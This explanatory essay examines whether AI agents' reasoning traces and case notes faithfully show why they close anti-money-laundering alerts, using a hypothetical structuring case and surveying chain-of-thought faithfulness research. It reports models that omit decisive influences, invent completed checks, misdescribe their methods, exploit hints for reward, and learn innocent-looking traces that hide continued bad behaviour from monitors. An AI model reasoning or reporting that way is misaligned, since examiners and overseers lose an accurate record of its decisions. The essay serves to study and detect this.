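# Whether a language-model agent's logged reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached an alert decision

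## What a compliance agent does with an alert and what its log holds

Banks in most countries have to look for signs that customers are laundering money, evading sanctions or hiding who they are. Software first compares payments with rules and past behaviour, compares names with sanctions lists, and raises an alert on anything that needs review. Traditionally, a person then worked through each alert, decided what to do and typed a few lines explaining why. Some banks now give part of this work to agents, which are programs in which a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) reads the file, requests more data through other software, recommends or makes a decision, and writes the explanation.

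A language model can write a good reason for closing an alert even if that reason played no part in its decision. The bank may still file the text as its official record, and an examiner from the bank's supervisory agency may read it a year later as an account of how the model reached the decision.

### One alert, from trigger to case note

OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a programming tutorial on anti-money-laundering (AML) analysis that uses synthetic data, includes a fictional home-goods wholesaler called Northstar Imports LLC. On 4 May 2026, the company receives three cash deposits: $9,200 at 09:20, $9,500 at 11:05 and $9,800 at 13:40. At 16:10 it wires $28,200, equal to 98.9% of the $28,500 deposited that day, to a supplier in the United Kingdom.

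The amounts look odd because American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Splitting a sum to avoid that report is an offence called structuring. Three deposits just under the threshold fit that pattern but don't prove it. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, told banks in a joint statement with the bank regulators that deposits near the threshold do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report, the confidential filing in which a bank tells the authorities about a customer. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the cash report. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank that knows several same-day deposits are by or for one person must treat them as a single transaction, in this case $28,500, so splitting the cash would do little to avoid the report at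 an attentive bank. It is still unclear where the cash came from and why it was deposited in three parts.

FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, the chapter that US examiners work from, describes how banks learn of suspicious activity. (The FFIEC is the council through which the federal bank regulators write common standards.) An employee may notice it, or the police may ask about a customer. Large banks mostly rely on a monitoring system that applies filters, such as one that lists cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or one that compares a customer with its own history and with similar customers. OpenAI's toy version looks for at least three cash deposits of $9,000 or more but less than $10,000, on the same day and in the same currency. It adds a second signal if a later wire that day amounts to at least 90% of the cash. Northstar triggers both signals. OpenAI labels these as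 demonstration rules, not regulatory thresholds.

An alert is only a reason to review an account, since an inheritance or a house sale can set one off. The 30-day deadline for a suspicious activity report does not start until a review has concluded that the activity is suspicious. The reviewer checks the account, what the bank knows about the customer's business, and perhaps the news, then chooses a disposition, the decision on the alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), which describes a prototype agent tested on synthetic data, uses three dispositions: dismiss, keep monitoring, or escalate. Banks and vendors have their own labels for much the same choices. An escalated alert gets a deeper investigation and, if necessary, goes to a person or committee with authority to decide on a report. A closed alert usually goes no further. In either case, the reviewer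 records the official reasons in a case note in the bank's case system.

A supervisor or quality-control team may read that note later to check the reviewer's work. Under the FFIEC procedures, examiners follow an alert through the entire process and then sample the bank's decisions, including decisions not to file, to see whether they are reasonable and adequately documented. If the bank filed a report, it must keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to FinCEN, law enforcement or a regulator on request, without a court order. Under FinCEN's 2025 answers, a bank has no duty to document a decision not to file, and if it chooses to, a short statement will usually suffice. An alert closed by mistake may therefore have much less documentation than one that led to a report.

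The next reviewer of the same customer also reads the log, and that reviewer may be a machine. Torres and colleagues let their agent retrieve earlier cases and their dispositions as evidence.

### Where agents do this work now

First National Bank of Omaha, a Nebraska bank with $34.6 billion in assets, uses two agents from Nasdaq Verafin, a vendor of financial-crime software. One handles sanctions alerts, and the other handles enhanced due diligence, the closer review that banks give to high-risk customers. Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* reports that the bank cut the time it spends on both by 50%. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports a broader claim from the bank, that agents halve the research time on fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. The vendor's case study mentions no fraud agent, so its narrower claim is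 safer to rely on.

In *Agentic AI* (2025), Hassouneh, a product executive at the vendor Nasdaq Verafin, describes the company's agents, which run on large language models. For each sanctions alert, the agent recommends either "Acknowledge" or "Review", points out name matches and differences in birth date or location, and pre-fills the analyst's notes. The due-diligence agent reviews earlier case documentation, transactions, risk factors and negative news. It then produces a recommendation and what Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic EDD Analyst* (2026) calls a "high-level summary explaining the rationale". A human analyst who opens the case finds a recommendation and the reasons for it already written.

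In a testimonial in Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce*, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, David Dawson, says the agents document every case consistently, which he thinks strengthens the bank's position with regulators. He adds that in the bank's quality checks, the agents identified 100% of the cases that needed further review. The testimonial gives no sample size or method. Neither claim shows that the notes give the agents' real reasons, because the 100% figure measures only decisions and consistent notes could all omit the same reason.

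In June 2026, Nasdaq Verafin (2026) reported that more than 650 institutions were using its agents and announced several additions that it expected to release in the third quarter. These included an agent for cash-structuring alerts like Northstar's and an option for agents to close false positives on their own, with each bank choosing how much human review to keep. The vendor's product page now lists both. At a bank that uses the option, a note can enter the record without anyone reading it, and a later reader has only the note and whatever else the bank has kept.

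### What the log holds

In this hypothetical example, a bank gives the Northstar alert to an agent of this sort. The example adds three invented facts to OpenAI's: an invoice for $28,200 from the British supplier, an earlier alert on Northstar that an analyst closed as harmless, and a customer file that names the company's owner. The outcome is also invented. The ready-made assessment in OpenAI's tutorial escalates the case, but here the agent closes it with this case note: "Outgoing wire of $28,200 matches supplier invoice on file. No further action."

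Behind those two sentences the log may contain any or all of the following.

- The prompt, meaning the standing instructions and the particulars of the alert. OpenAI's instructions tell the model to use three tools, to copy the computed figures as they stand, to treat the signals as prompts for review and not as proof of wrongdoing, and not to draft or file a report.
- The documents that the agent retrieved: the invoice, the note on the earlier alert, the customer file, perhaps the bank's policy on cash.
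- The tool log, which is the software's own record of each search or data request and what came back.
- The reasoning trace, the text that the model generates before its final answer, also known as its chain of thought. Some model providers return a reasoning summary in its place, a shortened rewrite of the trace.
- The disposition, in this case "close".
- The case note.

Ordinary software writes the tool log, so a request for the earlier alert appears there even if the model never mentions it again. The model writes the trace and, usually, the first version of the case note. Both are rationales in the broad sense of written text that gives reasons for a disposition, but they may not agree.

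In OpenAI's tutorial, the application holds the whole case, but the model gets the case data through tools. One tool returns the customer profile, another the transactions, and a third the results of the two checks, and each passes on only the fields its programmer chose. The tool log is therefore worth keeping, because the case file alone doesn't show what the model saw. The tutorial's code retains little about how the agent reached its assessment. The structured assessment has fields for findings, transaction numbers, gaps in the information and next steps, but none for a reasoning trace, and the code switches off the toolkit's own recording of the run. A validator recomputes the figures before a human reviewer decides whether the agent may draft a report, and the reviewer must give a reason of at least twelve characters. OpenAI presents the code as teaching material, not a production system,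 and a real bank would need durable audit records.

In the altered Northstar case, a fuller tool log might show that the agent fetched the invoice, the earlier alert and the customer file, while the case note mentions only the invoice. The other two records may have made no difference. Alternatively, the agent may have based its decision on the earlier alert's closure and cited the invoice because it was an acceptable reason, or something about the owner's name may have influenced the decision. The tool log and the case note would look the same in all three situations. A trace might help to tell them apart, if the bank has one and it can be trusted.

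### Faithful, plausible, grounded and correct

An agent's rationale can have some of four qualities without the others, but people who praise agents' explanations often fail to distinguish them. A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that in fact produced the disposition, and plausible if a competent reader finds it convincing. It is grounded if the evidence it cites supports its factual claims, and correct if the disposition it supports is the right one, given the full facts, the law and the bank's policy.

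They also require different evidence to check. A reader can judge plausibility from the note alone, but needs the file as well to check grounding. Correctness may depend on facts about Northstar that are not in the file, and faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model.

Because Northstar is fictional, we can suppose that the agent closed the alert because of the earlier closure, and that the owner had split a single sum of cash to avoid the currency report. The agent might then write, "Closed because an earlier alert on the same pattern of deposits was harmless." This note is faithful because it gives the actual reason for the decision. But it is not grounded, because the agent misread the earlier record, which concerned one large wire and no cash. Even if the earlier alert had matched, an experienced investigator would not accept an old closure as an explanation for new cash,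 and the disposition is wrong because the owner was evading the report.

In another version of this case, the facts are the same, but the agent writes in its note that the three deposits match sales receipts from a trade fair and that the wire pays for new stock. Most investigators would find that plausible. But the file contains no receipts, the fair played no part in the decision, and the deposits were still structured.

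A third note lists the three deposits and the wire, cites the transaction record for each, states that Northstar sells home goods according to its customer profile, and closes the alert. Every claim matches the records, so the note is grounded. But its argument is weak because it doesn't explain why a wholesaler would deposit cash three times in a day, each time just under $10,000. It also omits the earlier alert, which determined the outcome, and the outcome is still wrong.

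A decision can be correct even when the logged explanation is neither convincing nor faithful. Suppose the hidden facts are different, and the cash came from three honest sales that Northstar deposited as each buyer paid. Closing the alert is then correct. The agent, still swayed by the earlier closure, writes that the deposits total less than $10,000. A reviewer who adds up the deposits in the cited records will get $28,500 and reject the note. The explanation is also unfaithful, because the claimed total had no effect on the agent's decision.

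Writers on the subject do not always make these distinctions. Torres and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it is true to both "the evidence and decision logic", which includes grounding as well as faithfulness in the narrower sense. They rightly warn that a plausible but incorrect rationale can become a compliance problem, but a note can also be completely accurate and still omit what decided the case. Hassouneh says that detailed evidence in the notes makes every decision "defensible", which is at most a claim about grounding and plausibility.

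The invoice note from the altered case is grounded because the invoice exists and the amounts match. A busy reviewer might well find it plausible, although the invoice explains only where the money went, not where the cash came from. Whether the note is correct depends on the source of the cash, which the bank may never learn for certain. The FFIEC calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment", and banks have no obligation to confirm an underlying crime. If the earlier closure or the owner's name changed the outcome, the note is not faithful, because it omits an unstated influence, meaning a factor that changes the disposition but does not appear in the rationale. Checking the invoice against the wire would not reveal that influence.

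## How a stated reason can differ from the real one

Whether the invoice note on Northstar is faithful depends on what caused the agent's decision, and so on what the agent would have done if the invoice, the earlier alert or the customer file had been different.

### What produces the decision and what produces the text

The agent's disposition depends on the evidence the note cites, in this case the invoice and the wire, and on everything else the agent received: the earlier closure, the owner's name, the order of the documents, and the wording of the bank's instructions. The rationale also depends on all of these inputs, and often on the disposition itself, since a model that has just produced "close" tends to continue with text that fits. But nothing in the way a language model generates text makes the rationale list every cause of the disposition.

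This gives unstated influence a precise meaning. X is an unstated influence if R does not mention it and

P(D = close | do(X = x₁)) − P(D = close | do(X = x₀)) ≠ 0.

The first term is the probability that the agent closes the alert when someone sets X to the value x₁ and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. The second is the same probability with X set to x₀. The "do" means that X is changed deliberately, rather than that cases are selected because X already has that value. If a bank instead compared archived customers with and without an earlier closure, it could mix the effect of the old record with the effect of the customers' behaviour, because those with an earlier closure may be lower risk. The definition uses probabilities because the same model can give different answers to the same file on different runs.

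Suppose the bank runs the Northstar file 100 times with the earlier closure in it, and the agent closes the alert 90 times. The bank then removes the earlier closure and runs the file another 100 times, and the agent closes the alert 40 times. The closure rate has fallen by 0.5. If the notes cite only the invoice, the earlier closure is an unstated influence, because the outcome depended on it and a reader of the notes would not know. That influence isn't necessarily improper, since a human analyst might also have good reason to look at an old case.

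Unlike a case note written afterwards, a reasoning trace can be one of the causes of the disposition, because the model can draw on the trace while producing it.

A stated rationale can differ from the real reason for a decision in at least five ways. It may omit something that influenced the decision. The model may settle on an answer early and then write reasons for it, or a later model call may write the note from the disposition alone. Training may have rewarded reasons that look complete, and the text may report a check that never ran. The experiments described in this section used exam questions, mathematics, logic puzzles and general tests of tool use, not bank alerts.

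### Leaving a cause out

In the simplest case, the agent relies on the earlier closure but cites only the invoice. It isn't necessarily concealing anything, since case notes usually cite reasons like an invoice.

Something in an alert's file may influence the agent's disposition without appearing in its reasoning trace. If everything that mattered passed from the file into the trace and from the trace into the disposition, two runs with the same trace would end in the same disposition, whatever else the files contained. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought) reads a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues as a rejection of this simple model. The experiment used sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as whether the correct option always sat in the same position. The feature changed the models' answers but did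 not appear in their written reasoning, so at least some of its influence bypassed the text. How often models leave such an influence out of their reasoning varies widely between models and kinds of hint, as the next section describes.

### Settling early and writing reasons afterwards

A reasoning model, which is trained to write a long trace before it answers, may settle on its answer well before the trace reaches a conclusion. In the Northstar case, the earlier closure might tip the agent towards "close" as soon as it has read the file. It would then write several paragraphs about the deposits, the wire and the invoice before ending with "close", and a reviewer would mistake those paragraphs for deliberation.

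Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large models that anyone can download and inspect. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems. They cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer from what came before the cut, using three methods:

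- A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text.
- Forced answering, which stops the model partway and makes it choose an option at once.
- A monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial trace and named the answer it pointed to, if any.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, but the monitor did so only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They measured it by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during a trace, so a score near zero means that the two rose at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's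 confidence in the answer was at least 90% throughout.

One of those questions was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favoured an answer that fitted an old version of the language until step 38, when the trace turned to the difference between versions and both the text and the probe switched answers. Backtracking and reconsideration were less than half as common per step in traces where the probe stayed confident (0.020 against 0.045), so they do give some information about real uncertainty. The study found no consistent timing relationship between those moments and shifts in the probe's reading.

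Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in three other models without using probes. They cut the trace after each sentence and forced the model to answer. On average, the final answer became stable around the middle of the trace, often after a single sentence, and later rechecking hardly changed it. The text before that point did affect the answer. On competition mathematics problems, one of the models kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers in that text, compared with 95% when they altered numbers in the later text.

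The two studies differ on what drives early settling. Boppana and colleagues stress the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. Part of the disagreement may arise because Scalena and colleagues removed the easiest questions by dropping every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests why a model would settle on an answer early. A model that is already confident gains little by deriving the answer again, so it is under pressure to reason less and to discount any reasoning that points to a different answer. This is efficient when the early answer is right. Early settling may be most common on the alerts that agents close in bulk, if routine false positives are more like recall questions than graduate physics problems, but this is a guess.

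### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Boppana and colleagues' probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over positions in the trace. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached 28%, about chance, so the real probe was extracting information from the model rather than solving the questions itself.

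To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for a choice that compliance agents also face, whether to call a tool. They first used probes to predict the choice before the model wrote any reasoning. The probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then computed the average difference in activations between cases where the model called a tool and cases where it did not, and added or subtracted that difference while the model ran. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the difference was added or subtracted. An unrelated change of similar size reversed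 none.

The traces often supplied reasons for the reversed choice. In one example, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without intervention, the model concludes that it can't play music. With the altered activations, it reasons that it should set the volume to 100. The models were small, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports a weaker result for the one reasoning model it covers. Probes had some success in decoding that model's answer, but changing the activations rarely changed it.

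A probe may detect the word a model is about to write instead of a settled decision, because the activations just before a word must contain whatever is needed to produce it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on synthetic puzzles, at points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate. The model's activations predicted that candidate 96.6% of the time, but predicted the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%.

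They also report a counterexample. In a reasoning model working on MMLU questions, a setting much closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. They could not tell which difference between the two set-ups was responsible. The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* partly address this objection, since they need no probe and showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions.

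Models don't always settle on a decision early, either. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose whether to act or abstain. A probe did little better than a text-only baseline through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, and its score then rose to 0.976 at the end, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale.

Even a perfect probe for "close" would not show why the Northstar agent closed the alert. The agent might decide to close it immediately because of the invoice, then write a note citing the invoice. That note would be faithful even though the decision came early. Or the agent might deliberate at length in the trace but never mention the owner's name, which also influenced its decision. To tell these cases apart, the bank would have to change the records and rerun the agent on the file. This may be its only option, because a bank that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to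 the activations.

### When a later call writes the note

A bank's software can split the work between two model calls. The first call reads the Northstar file and returns "close". The second receives the file and the word "close", with an instruction to write the case note. It has no record of how the first call reached its decision, so it cites the best argument for closing that it can find in the file, which is the invoice. The note might match the real reason, but only if the second call inferred that reason or happened to pick it.

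*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studies models that choose actions from visual input. By design, the models give their decision before their reasons, so the written reasons cannot have influenced the decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes editing a trace to see whether the answer changes, which tests the step that makes the decision, from studying an explanation written after the answer is fixed. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the other.

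Models sometimes misdescribe their own methods after the fact. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with features that calculate the sum. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. If the software gives the note-writing call the trace from the deciding call, that call has more information to work from, but the note still omits whatever the trace left out.

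### Training for reasons that look complete

Suppose a vendor trains its agent on notes that reviewers have scored, and the reviewers prefer notes that cite a document and address each signal. They would score "Wire matches supplier invoice on file" higher than "An analyst closed something similar last year." Training then makes the agent more likely to write the invoice sentence, but it doesn't necessarily make the invoice matter more to the decision. The agent could keep relying on the old closure and stop mentioning it.

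Barez and colleagues report that when Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised models in training for suspicious-looking traces, the models learned to write harmless-looking ones while continuing the bad behaviour. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found that open-weight models often mentioned a misleading hint in the trace but left it out of the answer. He suggests that training that rewards only correct answers may cause this omission, but he did not test the explanation. According to *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), the RFEval evaluation showed that reinforcement-style training can make reasoning less faithful without lowering accuracy. A bank that tracked only the accuracy of its agent's dispositions would miss such a change.

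### Checks that never ran

The Northstar note might also read, "Searched news for the supplier, no adverse results." If the tool log contains no news search, the search did not happen and cannot be why the agent closed the alert. The agent may still have closed it for a different, valid reason.

The closest evidence among these studies comes from Esakkiraja and colleagues, who altered models and had two other language models judge how each reasoning trace changed. In one set of tests, the alteration pushed Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool. The two judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases where the decision reversed, and in 53 of those the trace invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. Because the researchers forced the reversals, the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent invents things. The inventions were also not false reports of completed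 searches.

Of the five routes, this one is the easiest to catch, because the bank only has to compare the note with the tool log. This check requires a complete log. If other software ran the news search beforehand and pasted the result into the prompt, the agent's own log would have no entry for it, and the note would still be accurate. Even a logged search doesn't prove that the result affected the disposition.

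### Whether a reasoning trace is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace should not count as an explanation of a model's answer unless someone has checked it by other means. The November 2026 revision (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four criteria for a faithful trace. Each step should be relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion should depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning should be sound. The trace should also include all the critical causes, though not every internal calculation.

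They call the criteria jointly necessary but also write that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. For alerts, soundness is better judged separately from faithfulness, because a reviewer would want to see a faithful record even of a bad argument.

A trace can meet the test of relevance and still be incomplete. *LIFT* (2025), which uses "faithful" in the narrower sense that the answer depends on the written steps, scores a step by changing it and measuring the effect:

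log p(answer | question, trace) − log p(answer | question, changed trace).

If the probability of "close" is 0.90 with the sentence about the invoice and 0.45 with a changed sentence, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The sentence affected the decision, but the earlier closure could have affected it too. Barez and colleagues also point out a weakness in the test. An edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model may change its answer because the text is odd.

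Barez and colleagues base their explanation for the gap on the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer processes many features in parallel, whereas a trace is a single line of text that can describe at most one of several routes to the answer. The routes can also be redundant. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, it still answered 12. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from smaller models. They worry that people rely on traces despite the gap. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers that use chain-of-thought reasoning, 21.7% had a method or safety argument that would fail if the trace were unfaithful, including 3 of the 13 papers on law and finance.

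People also give reasons other than their real ones, so a bank might fairly ask why an agent should meet a higher standard than an analyst. Barez and colleagues answer that people in critical jobs can be questioned and their accounts checked against documents, that training can teach a model to keep its reasons out of the text, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways they may not inspect a person's. Such inspection helps a bank only if it has access to the model's internals.

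The strongest reply is that when a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning, some of the real reasoning has to be in the trace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the trace as a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with a clue to the answer. Some clues were puzzles that the models could not work out without a trace. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors.

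However, METR used a relaxed standard under which a trace passed if it showed the main steps, even if it misstated where they came from. In METR's example, a trace passes when the model works through the clue's arithmetic but says the numbers came from a dream. That may be enough for someone watching for dangerous behaviour, but an examiner who wants to know which record an alert decision was based on also needs an accurate account of the source.

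Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, add that a trace is incomplete if it omits a hint, but the omission does not prove that the rest is invented, because the hint can still affect the decision through the written reasoning. For example, the old closure might lead the Northstar agent to write "this pattern is normal for the customer", and that sentence might then lead it to close the alert. The sentence would be a real step in the decision, even though the trace does not mention the old closure that prompted it.

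Barez and colleagues accept in their revision that reasoning traces can help models reach answers on hard tasks and that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. They also caution that models sometimes do better when given meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, so a gain from longer text doesn't prove that the meaning of the words caused it.

An alert involves both kinds of task. A model may well need to write the figures down to add up Northstar's three deposits and compare the total with the wire, in which case the trace would show that part of the work. But it doesn't need to work anything out to be swayed by an old closure or an owner's name. In METR's tests, models often used clues without acknowledging them when the clues needed no working out.

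## What experiments on reasoning models have found

Researchers plant hints in test questions and read the traces to measure how often models leave an influence out of their reasoning. None of the experiments in this section used bank alerts.

### How the hint experiment works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed four steps that are typical of the method.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
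2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. Young calls this the faithfulness rate, but "acknowledgement rate" is more exact, because a trace can acknowledge the hint and still omit something else that mattered.

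Suppose a model answers 200 questions and switches to the hinted option on 50 of them. If it acknowledges the hint in 30 of those 50 traces, the acknowledgement rate is 60%. The other 20 traces, 10% of the total, don't show why the model switched. A bank would want the 60% figure to judge how far to trust a trace when a cue has changed the outcome, and the 10% figure to know what share of all records would mislead.

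Some switches happen by chance, because almost any added sentence can change a close decision. If 5 of the 50 answers would have switched to the same option anyway, the hint did not influence them, and their traces should be left out of the count. If the hint appears in none of those 5 traces, the corrected rate is 30 out of 45, or 67%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended so that a random guess is unlikely to match the hinted answer.

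### The first results

A 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this method. Some of its prompts attributed an answer to an authority, as the Stanford professor hint does. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the study's result as less than 20%. That figure doesn't match those averages and may refer to particular hints.

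Chen and colleagues also found that traces that left out a hint the model had used tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily faithful. In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve open-weight models

Chen and colleagues tested only two models, but Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight reasoning models from nine families. He used 498 questions from the MMLU and GPQA Diamond tests and the same six kinds of hint. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the option named in one of the five text hints. The sixth hint only rearranged the options so that the target came first. It produced just 186 switches, and Young left it out of the main rates.

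He scored every switch in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 read the trace and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the second, a pipeline searched the trace for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and, if it found none, passed the trace to three other language models, which decided by majority vote.

| Family | Model | Acknowledgement rate, Sonnet judge | Acknowledgement rate, pipeline |
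|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Qwen | QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| AI2 | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| AI2 | OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| StepFun | Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% |
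| Baidu | ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| ByteDance | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All | All switches | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A model's size is a poor predictor of its rate. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates differed by almost 25 points under the Sonnet judge. Under the same judge, the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models did better than their predecessors. Young concludes that training matters more than size, which is plausible, but he compared finished models and did not vary the training.

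The kind of hint made a large difference too.

| Hint | What the model reads | Switches | Sonnet judge | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A data field lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
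| Unethical | Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledged the two social-pressure hints (consistency and sycophancy) less often than the two rule-breaking hints (grader and unethical), as judged by Sonnet. Young suggests that safety training teaches models to flag misconduct, and that admitting deference may conflict with training to reason independently, but he did not test this explanation. The wording of the hints may also have contributed, since the unethical hint included an explicit instruction to use the stolen answer.

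### How far the rate depends on the scorer

The pipeline reverses part of that result, giving sycophancy the highest acknowledgement rate of the five hints, at 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the Sonnet judge on the same traces. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), attributes the disagreement to what each method counts as acknowledgement. The phrase search accepts any mention of the hint, whereas the Sonnet judge requires a sign that the model relied on it. Of the 2,034 sycophancy traces, 883 passed the pipeline but failed the Sonnet judge, and 2 did the opposite.

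Suppose a trace begins, "The professor suggests C, but I'll work it out myself," and then builds an argument for C. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter reader wouldn't, because the trace presents the choice as the model's own. A case note on Northstar could have the same ambiguity: "Earlier alert reviewed. Outgoing wire matches supplier invoice. Close." It mentions the earlier alert but gives the invoice as the reason for closing the case. If the agent actually closed the case because of the earlier closure, a search for "earlier alert" would pass a note that misleads the examiner.

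Neither score is the true rate. Both methods rely only on the text, and Young checked them against each other but not against human readers. *Lie to Me* says the ranking of models is stable across the methods, but the figures in the companion paper don't support this. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. A bank that chose its model from a published ranking could choose a different one depending on the scorer.

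Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate is 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's. Young used more explicit hints, different scoring criteria, and possibly a later version of the model. The low result for consistency hints is more reliable, because their acknowledgement rate ranks last under the Sonnet judge and second to last under the pipeline.

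### When the model needs its trace

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the hint experiments are limited in what they can show, because a model doesn't need to do any reasoning to use a hint that names the answer. They argued, much as METR did, that a model can't hide reasoning it needs to write out.

Emmons and colleagues tested only Gemini models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the Emmons test on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a data field next to the question. A complex hint gave an arithmetic rule that the model had to work through to find the wrong answer.

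One study measured how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero in most models and to 5 points in GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always disclosed them. Qwen3.5-122B had the largest excess for complex hints, at 17 points, though it received a different kind of complex hint from the others.

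The experiment can't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it failed to decode it or because writing out the steps made it less willing to cheat. Some of Dhoot and colleagues' figures may also describe summaries of the reasoning rather than full traces, because they tested several models from the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4 series, whose providers return only summaries. OpenAI's researchers left those series out of a similar comparison for that reason.

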